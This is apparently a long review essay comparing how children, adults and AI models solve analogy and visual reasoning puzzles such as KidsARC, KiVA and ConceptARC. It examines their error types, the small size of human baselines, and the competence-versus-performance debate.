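| Set | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12 and over | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
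| Simple | 17.2% | 49.8% | 73.9% | 80.4% | 33.2% |
| Concept | not reported | 56.2% | 74.0% | 64.8% | 11.9% |

The average model scored between the two youngest groups on the simple set and far below every group on the concept set. However, the 20 remaining models' score of 11.9% is based on only about 19 correct answers out of 160, and no model solved three of the eight puzzles. The average also depends on which models the researchers could run, and GPT-4 and a few others did much better than the rest. All the models date from early 2024 or earlier.

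### Why the oldest group did worse on the concept set

People aged 12 and over scored 9 points lower on the concept set than 9- to 11-year-olds. Opiełka and colleagues don't discuss this gap, which may be due to chance. Judging from the reported spread of ages, the older group had about 44 people and the younger one perhaps 20 to 25. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 6.5 points, so a gap of 9 would not be unusual.

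If the gap is real, factors other than reasoning ability could explain it. Parents may have helped the children. Younger children could choose to go on to the concept set after finishing the simple one, so some of them had practiced and were probably keener than average. The older group was also very mixed, since about a quarter of the people who tried the concept set were 35 or older. Some of the adults may not have made much effort.

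Another possibility is that older people more often found a rule that fitted the example but wasn't in the answer key. The researchers could check this by looking for wrong grids that many older people produced. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), many of the people who failed certain ARC-style puzzles produced the same wrong grid, which suggests they used the same mistaken rule.

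64.8% is a poor estimate of what adults can do. People aged 12 and over got about one in five answers wrong even on the simple set, although the puzzles were designed for four- to eight-year-olds.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

Opiełka and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four types. In an invented example, A has a green cell in the top left corner and B has it in the top right. C has a green cell in the bottom left, so the expected answer has it in the bottom right. The table shows three wrong answers and the puzzle as a model would receive it, with 3 for green and 0 for black.

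| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| B | 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| C | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 |
| Expected answer | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 |
| Copy error | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 |
| Matrix error | 3 0 3 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 |
| Concept error | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 |

A copy error repeats one of the given grids, here C, exactly or with small changes. A matrix error combines the given grids. The one in the table is an element-wise union, which colors every cell that is colored in A, B or C:

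D = A ∨ B ∨ C

A concept error applies the right idea incorrectly, for example by moving the cell to the right but not far enough. The fourth type, "other", covers everything else. Two raters classified the answers without knowing which came from people. They agreed on 75% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion, so the boundaries between the types are somewhat unclear.

Copying was the most common error among children up to eight and quickly became rarer with age. Models often copied too, although the GPT models seldom did. Matrix errors on the concept set were more common in models than in people, and models made very few concept errors. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models share a fallback strategy with young children but also make errors that are not humanlike.

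The fact that children and models both copy is weak evidence that they use the same strategy. Adults copy too, and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced the puzzles that the concept set is based on, treats copying the input grid as a sign that the person has given up. A young child may copy C because it goes with the question or because she doesn't know what else to draw, while a language model may copy it because repeating earlier text is often a likely way to continue.

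### Whether matrix errors come from the digits

Some matrix errors come from the digits used to encode colors. On one simple puzzle, models seem to have subtracted teal (4) from purple (6) and answered orange (2). A child who sees only the colors can't make this mistake.

The union is harder to interpret. A person could produce it without numbers, by imagining the three grids drawn on transparent sheets and stacked. But adding the digits in each position gives the same result in the example above, because black is 0 and no two grids color the same cell. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using puzzles in which the colored cells overlap. If two grids have a 3 in the same cell, a union gives 3 and addition gives 6.

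Opiełka and colleagues doubt that the digits fully explain the models' matrix errors, because GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, also made many errors when given both the pictures and the digits. They included the digits because GPT-4V did worse with pictures alone. Mitchell (2023) reports the same result on similar puzzles in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. Since GPT-4V still had the digits, its errors don't show what it would do without digits to combine.

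A better test is to replace the digits with symbols that have no numerical value. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tried this with GPT-5.2 on ARC puzzles, using "!" for 0, "?" for 1 and so on. Averaged over two runs, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor. They think training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the digits. The symbols may also have been harder to process for other reasons, such as how they are split into tokens. The test doesn't show whether matrix errors became rarer, but it shows that an arbitrary choice of code affects a model's score. Changing the colors in a puzzle would presumably affect a child's score much less.

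More recent evidence suggests that models' errors are more like people's than they had seemed. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took short programs that solve ARC puzzles correctly and had a language model search for small edits that would make each one produce a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers they studied, both from people and from recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The edited programs suggest that people and models both tend to oversimplify, for instance by choosing the rightmost object when the correct rule is to choose the least common one.

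Different rules often produce the same wrong grid, so an answer that matches one rule's output doesn't prove that the solver used that rule. Still, if recent models make many errors that fit rules close to the correct one, the early models in KidsARC may have made few concept errors because they were weak, rather than because models and people differ in a basic way.

### Puzzles with two right answers

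Two of the concept puzzles each have two valid solutions, one that uses the idea of inside and outside and one that just removes certain rows or columns. A solver's choice between them gives a clue to the rule it used but doesn't affect its score. People chose the inside-outside solution in 115 of their 141 correct answers (82%), and models chose it in 1 of 7 (14%).

Seven answers are too few for a good estimate of how often models choose the inside-outside solution. The 95% confidence interval runs from nearly 0% to about 58%, so they might choose it more than half the time. They are still unlikely to share people's preference, because if they did, the chance of getting one or no inside-outside answers in seven would be about 1 in 4,000. Both calculations treat the seven answers as independent, which they may not be. Some of the models in the study are closely related, such as two sizes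 of Vicuna, and a single model could have given two of the answers.

Counting only correct answers may also distort the comparison. The 88 people got 80% of their answers to these two puzzles right, while the 20 models got 18% right. An answer that applied the inside-outside solution but had one digit in the wrong place would not be counted. If that solution is harder to carry out in digits, counting only correct answers will understate how often models tried it.

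The format could affect the preference itself. A row of the grid is a line of text to the model, so removing it is a simple edit. A person can easily see in a picture whether a cell is inside a shape, but has to work it out from rows of digits. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) found that models that accept both text and images generalize differently from text than from images. Researchers could give adults the same two puzzles as digits to find out how much of the difference in KidsARC is due to the format.

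Ambiguous puzzles are a useful diagnostic, but KidsARC probably contains more ambiguity than the researchers intended. ARC puzzles usually have two to five examples, while KidsARC puzzles have only one. LeGris and colleagues estimate that, of the human errors on ARC they could reproduce, 1.7% came from rules that fitted every example and 20.9% from rules that fitted only some. KidsARC has no further examples to rule out such partial rules, so some answers marked wrong may follow from a rule that fits the example.

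### Right answers for unintended reasons

Beger and colleagues compared digits with images more directly. They gave three reasoning models the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC, which are designed to be easy for people, and asked for the answer and the rule. Raters judged whether each rule used the concept the puzzle's designers intended. The figures for people come from an earlier study in which participants saw images. The models in the table could write and run code.

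| Solver | Solved as digits | Solved as images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 18.6% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | 7.3% |

The last column covers puzzles given to the models as digits and to people as images. In one puzzle, the solver has to give the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to be the right color. Relying on the numbers can also lead to errors. In a puzzle that required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the objects by size, used the color codes to break ties, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer.

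If only correct answers with the intended rule count, o3 solved about 55% of the puzzles (0.756 × 72.7%). People solved between 54% and 68%; the figure is a range because the raters could not classify the rules behind 19% of people's correct answers. So o3's small lead over people becomes a tie at best, and o3 may be as much as 13 points behind.

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the digit version overstates how well models reason with humanlike abstractions. This seems right, but an unintended rule can still come from analogical reasoning. Claude found a pattern that held in the examples and applied it to a new grid, which is roughly what solving an analogy problem involves. This is hard to compare with people's reasoning because the pattern involved the order of the color codes, which was present in the digit version but not visible in the colored grids people solved.

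With images, by contrast, accuracy understates what the models worked out. For example, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%, and Gemini gave it for 23.5% but solved only 5.8%. The raters found signs of visual errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid, in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Unlike KidsARC's human participants, the models also had to translate colors into digits when they answered, so they could lose points by mixing up the codes. But Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) found in *ARCANA* that images helped models with some kinds of grid puzzle that depend on recognizing a shape, such as a cat.

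The rule a model writes down may not be the one it used, although the raters found that rule and grid matched in over 90% of cases. The earlier study collected people's rules only for correct answers, so the rules behind the models' errors can't be compared with people's. Beger and colleagues also acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colors. Researchers could test this with adults, but not with three-year-olds who can't yet read numbers.

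## Picture analogies that three-year-olds can solve

KiVA, short for Kid-inspired Visual Analogies, shows children and models the same pictures rather than rows of digits. In a typical item, a toy appears once on the left and twice on the right. The solver picks the before-and-after pair that shows the same change in a new object. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) built KiVA from 1,400 examples of such changes, 100 for each of 14 specific changes, using 3D models of toys and household objects. They also made a harder set for adults.

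| What changes | KiVA | Added in KiVA-adults |
|---|---|---|
| Color | To red, green or blue | To yellow or gray |
| Size | Doubled or halved | Height or width alone |
| Number | One or two objects more or fewer | Multiplied or divided by two or three |
| Rotation | 90° either way, or 180° | 45° and 135° |
| Reflection | Across one axis | Across both axes |

### Three questions about one change

Each item consists of up to three multiple-choice questions:

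1. What kind of thing changed, such as size or number? A blind guess is right 25% of the time.
2. How did it change, for example by one object or by two? A guess is right 33% of the time. Solvers get this question only if they answered the first one correctly.
3. Which of three pairs shows the same change in a new object? A guess is again right 33% of the time, and everyone gets this question.

These figures leave out a "doesn't apply" option. A solver who chose blindly among all the options would score 20%, 25% and 25%.

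The three questions roughly follow the steps of solving an analogy, so they help show where a solver went wrong. A solver who gets the first question wrong probably didn't notice the change or can't name it. One who gets only the second wrong noticed the kind of change but not its amount or direction. Errors on the third question are harder to interpret, because the solver may be unable to apply the change to a new object or may misjudge the pictures in the answer options, which are three more before-and-after pairs to compare.

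### Forty-two children and four models

The 42 children were three to five years old, with an average age of 4.1. Each did 10 items, two for each kind of change, so the child baseline is 420 answers to the third question, or 84 per kind of change. If children's true accuracy on rotation were 75%, an estimate from 84 answers would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. At least three of the 250 adults did each item in the full set.

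An experimenter read the questions aloud to the children in simpler words, told them they were picture detectives and gave them stickers for correct answers. The simpler wording did not help adults or models, so using the original wording probably did not put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers excluded any human participant who failed to pass a practice item within three attempts. They did not screen the models this way, and two of the four, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, did no better than chance at KiVA. The child average therefore covers only children who had understood the task, while the model results include some models that may not have.

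The models did best on the first question. GPT-o1, GPT-4V and MANTIS beat the children at recognizing that a color had changed or that an object had rotated. The models did worse on the second question and worse still on the third, where GPT-o1, the strongest of the four, scored below the children on number and reflection. Children did about equally well on all five kinds of change, though slightly worse on rotation. Adults were nearly perfect throughout.

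On the third question, GPT-o1 tended to make more errors where children made more errors and where adults took longer to answer. Yiu and colleagues find these similarities intriguing but say they don't mean that such different systems work in the same way. The correlation with children is hard to rely on because their accuracy varied little between the kinds of change, and each of the 14 specific changes got only about 20 to 40 answers from them, so much of the variation in their errors could be noise. Even a solid correlation could reflect visual recognition rather than reasoning, since a rotated object may be harder for both children and GPT-o1 to recognize.

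### A possible shortcut in the standard set

In KiVA, the new object starts with the same number, size, color or orientation as the object in the example. If the example goes from one toy to three, the new object also starts as one, so a child could ignore the "before" picture and still answer correctly by choosing the option with three. Similarly, if the example ends up red, the child could choose the red option.

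KiVA-adults blocks this shortcut by giving the new object a different starting point. If one toy becomes three, two of the new object should become four. Ten children tried this version, and none did better than chance.

One explanation is that the children who passed KiVA had been matching end results instead of changes. But KiVA-adults also has harder changes, such as 45° turns and multiplication, and ten children is a small sample. A better test for both children and models would keep the standard items but hide the example's "before" picture, much as the C-only test hides A and B in word analogies. If children or models still chose correctly, their scores on the full items would be weak evidence of analogical reasoning.

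### How the verbal questions helped the children

The researchers added the first two questions to find out where solvers go wrong, but the questions also affected children's performance. In a follow-up using number, rotation and reflection problems, 20 new children and 200 new adults answered only the third question. The children did worse than those who had answered all three. The adults were about as accurate as the earlier adults but slower.

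The questions could help by giving children words for the change. Christie and Gentner had found that using the words "same" and "different" helped preschoolers match pairs. The questions could also help by making children look at the example for longer. The second question also confirms the child's first answer, because it appears only if that answer was correct and all its options concern the right kind of change. A child who is asked whether there is one more toy or two more can rule out that the toy also turned around.

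As Yiu and colleagues say, KiVA doesn't require specific language skills, since children can answer the third question even if they got the others wrong. But the follow-up suggests that language still affects their scores. The main results therefore show what preschoolers can do when an adult has just talked them through the change. Children who know fewer words for such changes, or who speak another language at home, may benefit less from that help.

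Without the verbal questions, GPT-o1 did equally well on number, worse on rotation and better on reflection. Reflection was one of the two areas where it had trailed the children, so if the children's drop extended to reflection, the gap there was smaller without the questions. How far GPT-o1 trailed a four-year-old therefore depended partly on two questions that were meant only as diagnostics.

### Later scores

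In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 700 KiVA items to three other models. The table shows the models' accuracy when they received only the pictures and the questions.

| Model | What changed | How it changed | Same change, new object | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 81.0% | 39.3% | 30.7% |
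| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 35.1% |

Gemini and Claude described the change almost equally well, but Claude was barely above chance on the third question, which required finding the same change in a new object. Its answers to that question also seem to have had little to do with its descriptions. If success on each of the three questions were independent of the others, Claude would get all three right on 0.993 × 0.810 × 0.393 ≈ 32% of the items, and it did so on 31%. The same calculation for Gemini gives 71%, but it got all three right on 76%, so it was more likely to pick the right picture when it had described the change correctly.

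Das and colleagues also tried a system that identified the change and then gave the model a hint about it, which raised Claude's score on the third question from 39% to 57%. With letter strings, GPT-4 could apply a relation that the question named but couldn't work one out from an example. Claude's main difficulty with KiVA looks like the reverse, since it could usually name the change but often failed to find it again.

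KiVA is public, so Das and colleagues cannot rule out that the models were trained on it. Exposure might explain part of Gemini's 87%, although Claude could have been trained on it too and showed little benefit. The study did not test children, so Gemini's score can't be compared directly with preschoolers' scores. All three models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Specialized systems have done better. KiVA was a guest track in a 2025 competition on visual perception, which Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) summarize. The second-placed entry, described in jsalvasoler (2025), *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge*, reached 95.9% with a vision-only network designed for this one task. A Siamese network runs different pictures through the same encoder and compares the results, so it can check whether two changes match. There is no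 reason to expect this network to solve a verbal analogy such as "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?" A near-perfect KiVA score can therefore come from a very narrow skill, and showing that a child or a general-purpose model has a broader one requires evidence from other tests.

### Analogy or eyesight

A solver has to see a change before reasoning about it. If a model can't tell a left-facing shoe from a right-facing one, it will fail a reflection analogy however well it reasons. The test would then be hard for a reason unrelated to reasoning, as a printed test would be for a child who can't read.

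One of KiVA's checks suggests that difficulty seeing the images lowered GPT-o1's scores. The model did significantly better on the same color, size and number analogies when the example and the three options came as four separate images rather than one combined image. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) offers a likely reason. Models have trouble processing scenes with several objects, so they fail visual analogies whether or not they can reason about relations. But splitting up the image did not help with rotation or reflection, so something else must have caused those errors.

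Another approach is to replace the pictures with words. In *VOILA* (2025), a test that asks models to complete picture analogies, performance improved by 27% when text replaced the images. This suggests that models have considerable difficulty interpreting the images, although a verbal description also leaves them less reasoning to do because it picks out the features that matter.

*VisAnalog* (Li, Chickering and colleagues, 2026) kept the pictures and used a more precise control. For each item, the researchers applied the same one to four edits, including rotations, flips and color shifts, to two photographs, A and C, to produce B and D. The model sees A, B and C and answers a four-option question about D, which stays hidden. In one control, the researchers showed the model D, which left no analogy to solve. In another, they showed C and told the model which edits to apply. The table gives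 the results for two open models, and the accuracies for D are calculated from the reported gaps.

| Model and number of edits | A, B and C | C and the named edits | D itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B, one edit | 51.3% | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, four edits | 26.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one edit | 58.4% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, four edits | 30.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |

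Both models did much better with D, the answer image, in view, so poor reading of D can't explain all their errors, but it explains a lot of them on the simplest items. With one edit, Qwen3-VL got 42% of the analogies wrong, and it still got 26% of the questions wrong when it could see D. KiVA items have only one change each, so they are closer to the one-edit items than to those with four edits.

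Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out the change from A to B, because telling the models the edits helped so much. However, naming the edits removes the need both to compare two detailed photographs to see what changed and to reason from the example, so the improvement could come from either.

The way they selected questions also makes vision look less important than it is. To remove faulty questions, they kept only those that at least one of two other models could answer with D in view. This would also have removed questions about details that models can't see, so a model's accuracy with D in view is probably higher than it would be on an unfiltered set.

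KiVA could add a similar control, in which a researcher shows the new object after its change and asks which of the three options matches it. Children and models that fail this have trouble with the pictures, so their errors on the full item would be weak evidence about their ability to reason by analogy. Nearly all four-year-olds would presumably pass, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be an interesting model to test.

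### Where current models still make visual errors

The models in these studies are old and may not represent how well current models perceive images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with images. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. An AI judge sorted the wrong answers of all 18 models by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception, and a second AI judge attributed 72%.

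The most common errors were misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These resemble GPT-o1's weaknesses in KiVA, where it did worse than children on changes in reflection and number. That makes it more plausible that GPT-o1 failed there because it couldn't see the changes properly.

More reasoning did not help much with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions and by 3 on visual ones. To get credit for a question, the model had to answer four versions of it correctly on four tries each. If the model had mostly been reasoning badly about what it saw, more reasoning should have raised its visual score more.

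Different questions were also difficult for people and for models. Among the first versions of the questions, people did best on visual ones (84%, compared with 83% for models) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%, compared with 98% for models). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, whereas it was positive in KiVA, where all the items were pictures. The comparison is rough, because people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, and the researchers had chosen questions that at least one model got wrong. But it suggests that switching a test from text to pictures can help people and hurt models, so the total score on a test that used both would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

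None of this tests visual analogies directly. Kelly and colleagues had planned a category for analogies, but none of its questions passed their quality checks. Many of the visual errors also involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, whereas KiVA shows fewer than eight objects at a time, without clutter. The best current models may therefore process KiVA's pictures well enough for the third question to measure something other than visual perception.

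The study also tests people less strictly than models. It presents the models as unreliable because they don't succeed every time, but the raters didn't have to answer each question four times, in four versions. Individual raters got 90.8% of the final questions right, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another collection of visual questions that people find easy, recommends establishing, independently of how models do, that people can solve the tasks. That would avoid choosing questions because models fail them, though it wouldn't make up for testing people less strictly.

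### How many children make a baseline

Two other visual tests from 2026 compare models with children. Neither focuses on analogy, but both include some pattern puzzles, and they show how much child baselines can vary.

| Test | Children | Questions per child | Total answers | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiVA | 42, ages 3–5 | 10 | 420 | at most 420 of 1,400 |
| BabyVision | 80, ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 | 20 | 1,600 | 20 of 388 |
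| KidVis | 3, ages 6–7 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 of 500 |

A baseline samples both children and questions. BabyVision and KidVis collected about the same number of answers, but BabyVision provides more information about how children differ, while KidVis provides more about how questions differ.

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 children at each of four ages, all from one school, and gave each group a 45-minute class period. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds and about 20 percentage points worse than the six-year-olds. Most other models did worse than the three-year-olds. This short version of the test had 20 questions, so a 20-point gap is four questions, and a different selection could have made it noticeably larger or smaller. The full test has 22 types of question, so the short version couldn't include one of each.

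The three-year-olds' scores are also the least trustworthy. Questions in the full test average 26 words, so an adult must have read them out or explained them, and how the adult did this could have affected their scores a good deal. A 45-minute session is long for a child that age. Chen and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that even three-year-olds solve these tasks effortlessly. If Gemini was 20 points behind the six-year-olds, it scored at most 80%, and the three-year-olds scored less than Gemini.

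The adult baseline covers all 388 questions and comes from 16 people, each with at least a bachelor's degree. They averaged 94.1%, compared with 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it is a gap between the model and educated adults, although the test's name may make readers think of babies.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests children and 20 models on ten tasks, such as tracing tangled lines, reading clocks and putting together jigsaws. The children averaged 95.3 out of 100, and GPT-5, the best model, averaged 67.3. The paper calls the children's score a "physiological baseline", but it comes from three children. If their averages had a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for children in general would extend about 12 points either side of 95.3, which is still well above GPT-5's score.

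A bigger concern is that the three children were probably more able or better motivated than most. They averaged about 94 on a group of tasks that includes reading clocks, which many six-year-olds are still learning to do, and they got through 500 questions, which takes unusual patience. A confidence interval doesn't account for this because it assumes that the children are a random sample. The result is good evidence that some six- and seven-year-olds see these pictures much better than GPT-5 does, but weak evidence about the average child.

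Baselines for adults can be just as weak. For VisAnalog, two people answered 40 questions, 10 for each number of edits, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their scores of 90% and 100% therefore reflect two people working together, while the models worked alone. Li and colleagues describe this baseline as a sanity check, and it can support little more than that.

KiVA's 42 children are enough to show that preschoolers as a group can do the task, but too few to show much about three-year-olds in particular or about which of the 14 changes children find hardest. To support a claim about a particular age, a study would need dozens of children of that age, from more than one school, answering enough questions of each type to show which ones they find difficult. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which includes matrix puzzles, comes closer to meeting this standard.

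## Unequal instructions and hidden task demands

Preschoolers tested on KiVA solved more analogies when an adult first asked them what had changed. Although the extra questions contained some hints, it is more likely that the shorter version of the test underestimated the children's reasoning than that the questions improved it. Psychologists describe this as a gap between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" makes a performance error, because they know how the verb works.

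Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains how separating performance from competence helps in research on babies. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore put on puppet shows for them in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they did expect unsupported objects to fall.

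Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

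The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because anyone can blame a failure on an unnamed obstacle. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, notes that critics have called claims about competence unfalsifiable. Researchers can test such a claim by naming the obstacle, removing it without giving away the answer, and checking whether the score rises.

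### Writing an answer or choosing one

Developmental psychologists call these obstacles task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish lowering these demands from making a test easier. In an arithmetic test, removing a story around the sums lowers the task demands, while using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic itself easier.

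They wanted to know whether task demands hold back weaker language models more than stronger ones, as they seem to do with younger and older children. They tested 13 base models, which are models trained only to predict text, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For analogies they used digit puzzles from the Webb group's work on GPT-3, such as this one:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
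|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| Row 2 | 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The middle digit stays the same within each row. The first digits in a row are always 5, 8 and 1 in some order, and the last digits are 3, 2 and 7, so the answer is 8 2 3.

In the more demanding version, the model had to write the missing digits. In the less demanding version, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities it gave to each answer in a fixed set and counted the most probable one as its choice. Suppose a model gives a probability of 20% to the right answer and 25% to a wrong answer that isn't among the options. It will probably fail when it has to write the answer and succeed when it has to choose, although its probabilities are the same in both cases.

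Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The gap on analogies tended to shrink as models got larger, except in the Pythia family. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training, and its ability showed up earlier when it only had to choose an answer.

The analogy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can guess right when it chooses from a list of options but hardly ever when it has to write the answer. The table shows what would happen with eight options if a model chose at random whenever it couldn't solve a puzzle and writing the answer added no difficulty.

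| Puzzles the model can solve | Score when writing | Score when choosing | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 0.89 |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 70% | 74% | 0.19 |

The gap shrinks as ability grows, as Hu and Frank predicted, even though neither method masks ability. Guessing could therefore produce at least part of their result.

Their grammar test doesn't have this problem. They either asked a model to answer "1" or "2" to say which of two sentences was more grammatical, or checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. A guess is right half the time with both methods. The models generally did better on the probability check, and the gap again tended to shrink with model size, although it stayed fairly flat in two of the model families. A similar gap also shrank with size when the models had to predict the last word of a passage, where there were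 no options to guess from. So the general claim has more support than the analogy tests alone provide.

Choosing an answer can be harder than producing one. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, and suggest the reason was that the study's wrong options were especially tempting. A child might likewise choose "egg" from a list but say "coop" if given no options.

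### Forty practice trials against none

Lampinen reexamined a comparison in which people had done better than language models on a difficult grammar task. A typical test sentence begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", and the next word should be "interrupts" rather than "interrupt", because the boy is the one interrupting. The two plural nouns make it easy to choose the plural verb by mistake.

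The people had done 40 training trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had received no instructions or examples. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, a few correct sentences before each question, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." These examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test, and none had the hardest structure. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong verb in the hardest condition, where guessing would give 50%.

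| What came before the question | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Smaller model, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.8% | not reported |
| Two examples | 19.2% | 24.6% |
| Eight examples | 15.8% | 21.6% |

According to a caption in the same article, all of Chinchilla's error rates with eight examples were below 10%, but the table of results includes one of 15.8%. Either figure is far below 91.8%, and both models did better than people in the hardest condition.

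The two short sentences probably indicated to Chinchilla what kind of text should follow, since they could hardly have taught it how verbs agree with nouns. A base model learns from all sorts of writing, including hurried forum posts with bad grammar, so without context little would lead it to produce careful prose over other kinds. Eight examples without nested clauses also brought the error rate well below people's, so the model wasn't just copying the structure of its examples.

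When Lampinen added another level of nesting, Chinchilla's error rate rose to 38.7%, which was still lower than people's error rate on the hardest of the original sentences. People were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw one of these sentences after training. They may have improved with practice, but the evidence from 55 people, who each saw the hardest structure five times, is inconclusive (p = 0.063).

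The comparison is still unequal because the people read Italian and looked for errors, while the models read English and predicted the next verb. Examples also don't help every model equally. Lampinen cites a study in which examples helped models work out which properties one thing inherits from another, but the benefit depended on the model, and people remained more reliable.

### What a fair test should equalize

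Firestone suggests making comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each side a different task that makes the same demands. In one experiment that gave people machine limits, they had to label patterns of visual noise using only the labels available to an image-recognition program. They agreed with the program's strange answers more often than chance would predict. An answer such as "crossword puzzle" looks less absurd when the alternatives are "bagel" and "starfish".

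Not every failure can be blamed on an unfair test. Firestone gives the example of a study of nine image-recognition networks, which could learn to judge whether two shapes touched but stayed at or near chance when judging whether the shapes were the same. Firestone concludes that this was a real difference in ability. Those networks are much older and narrower than current models.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of comparing animals or machines with an idealized person "anthropofabulation". For example, researchers have tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with a stranger behind Plexiglas, then treated the difference in scores as a difference between species. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar tests, where a critic might demand near-perfect accuracy from a model while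 ignoring people's mistakes. Lampinen's remedy is to test people on the same items instead of assuming they would succeed.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf also argue that researchers too often treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability. They use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that, even when a model succeeds, its method can't be general if it differs from the human one. A program with a general method for addition can add even if no person adds that way, unlike a program that only looks up memorized sums.

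One objection is that human thinking should be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of this kind of reasoning. They answer that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that matching them shouldn't be part of the definition.

This is a good argument that an unfamiliar method isn't enough reason to deny that a model can solve analogies. But it doesn't establish that a child's score and a model's score measure the same ability, because two solvers can both have general methods and still find different items hard. Buckner also warns that when people define a competence differently, a disagreement about values can look like one about evidence. For example, someone who counts tracking letter positions unaided as part of analogical reasoning will judge GPT-4's use of code differently from someone who doesn't.

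### The objection to tuning prompts

Researchers can quickly try many wordings on a model, but few would give a class of seven-year-olds five versions of the same test. Comparing the model's best result with the children's only result favors the model. In the letter-string study, the model scores came from the best of five wordings, while the children got only one.

Part of the advantage a model gets from using its best-scoring wording is luck. If five wordings are equally good but each measured score is off by about 3 points at random, the best score will be about 1.16 × 3 ≈ 3.5 points too high on average. Researchers can remove this error by choosing the wording on one set of items and reporting scores on another. The model would still have instructions that suit it, while the children may not.

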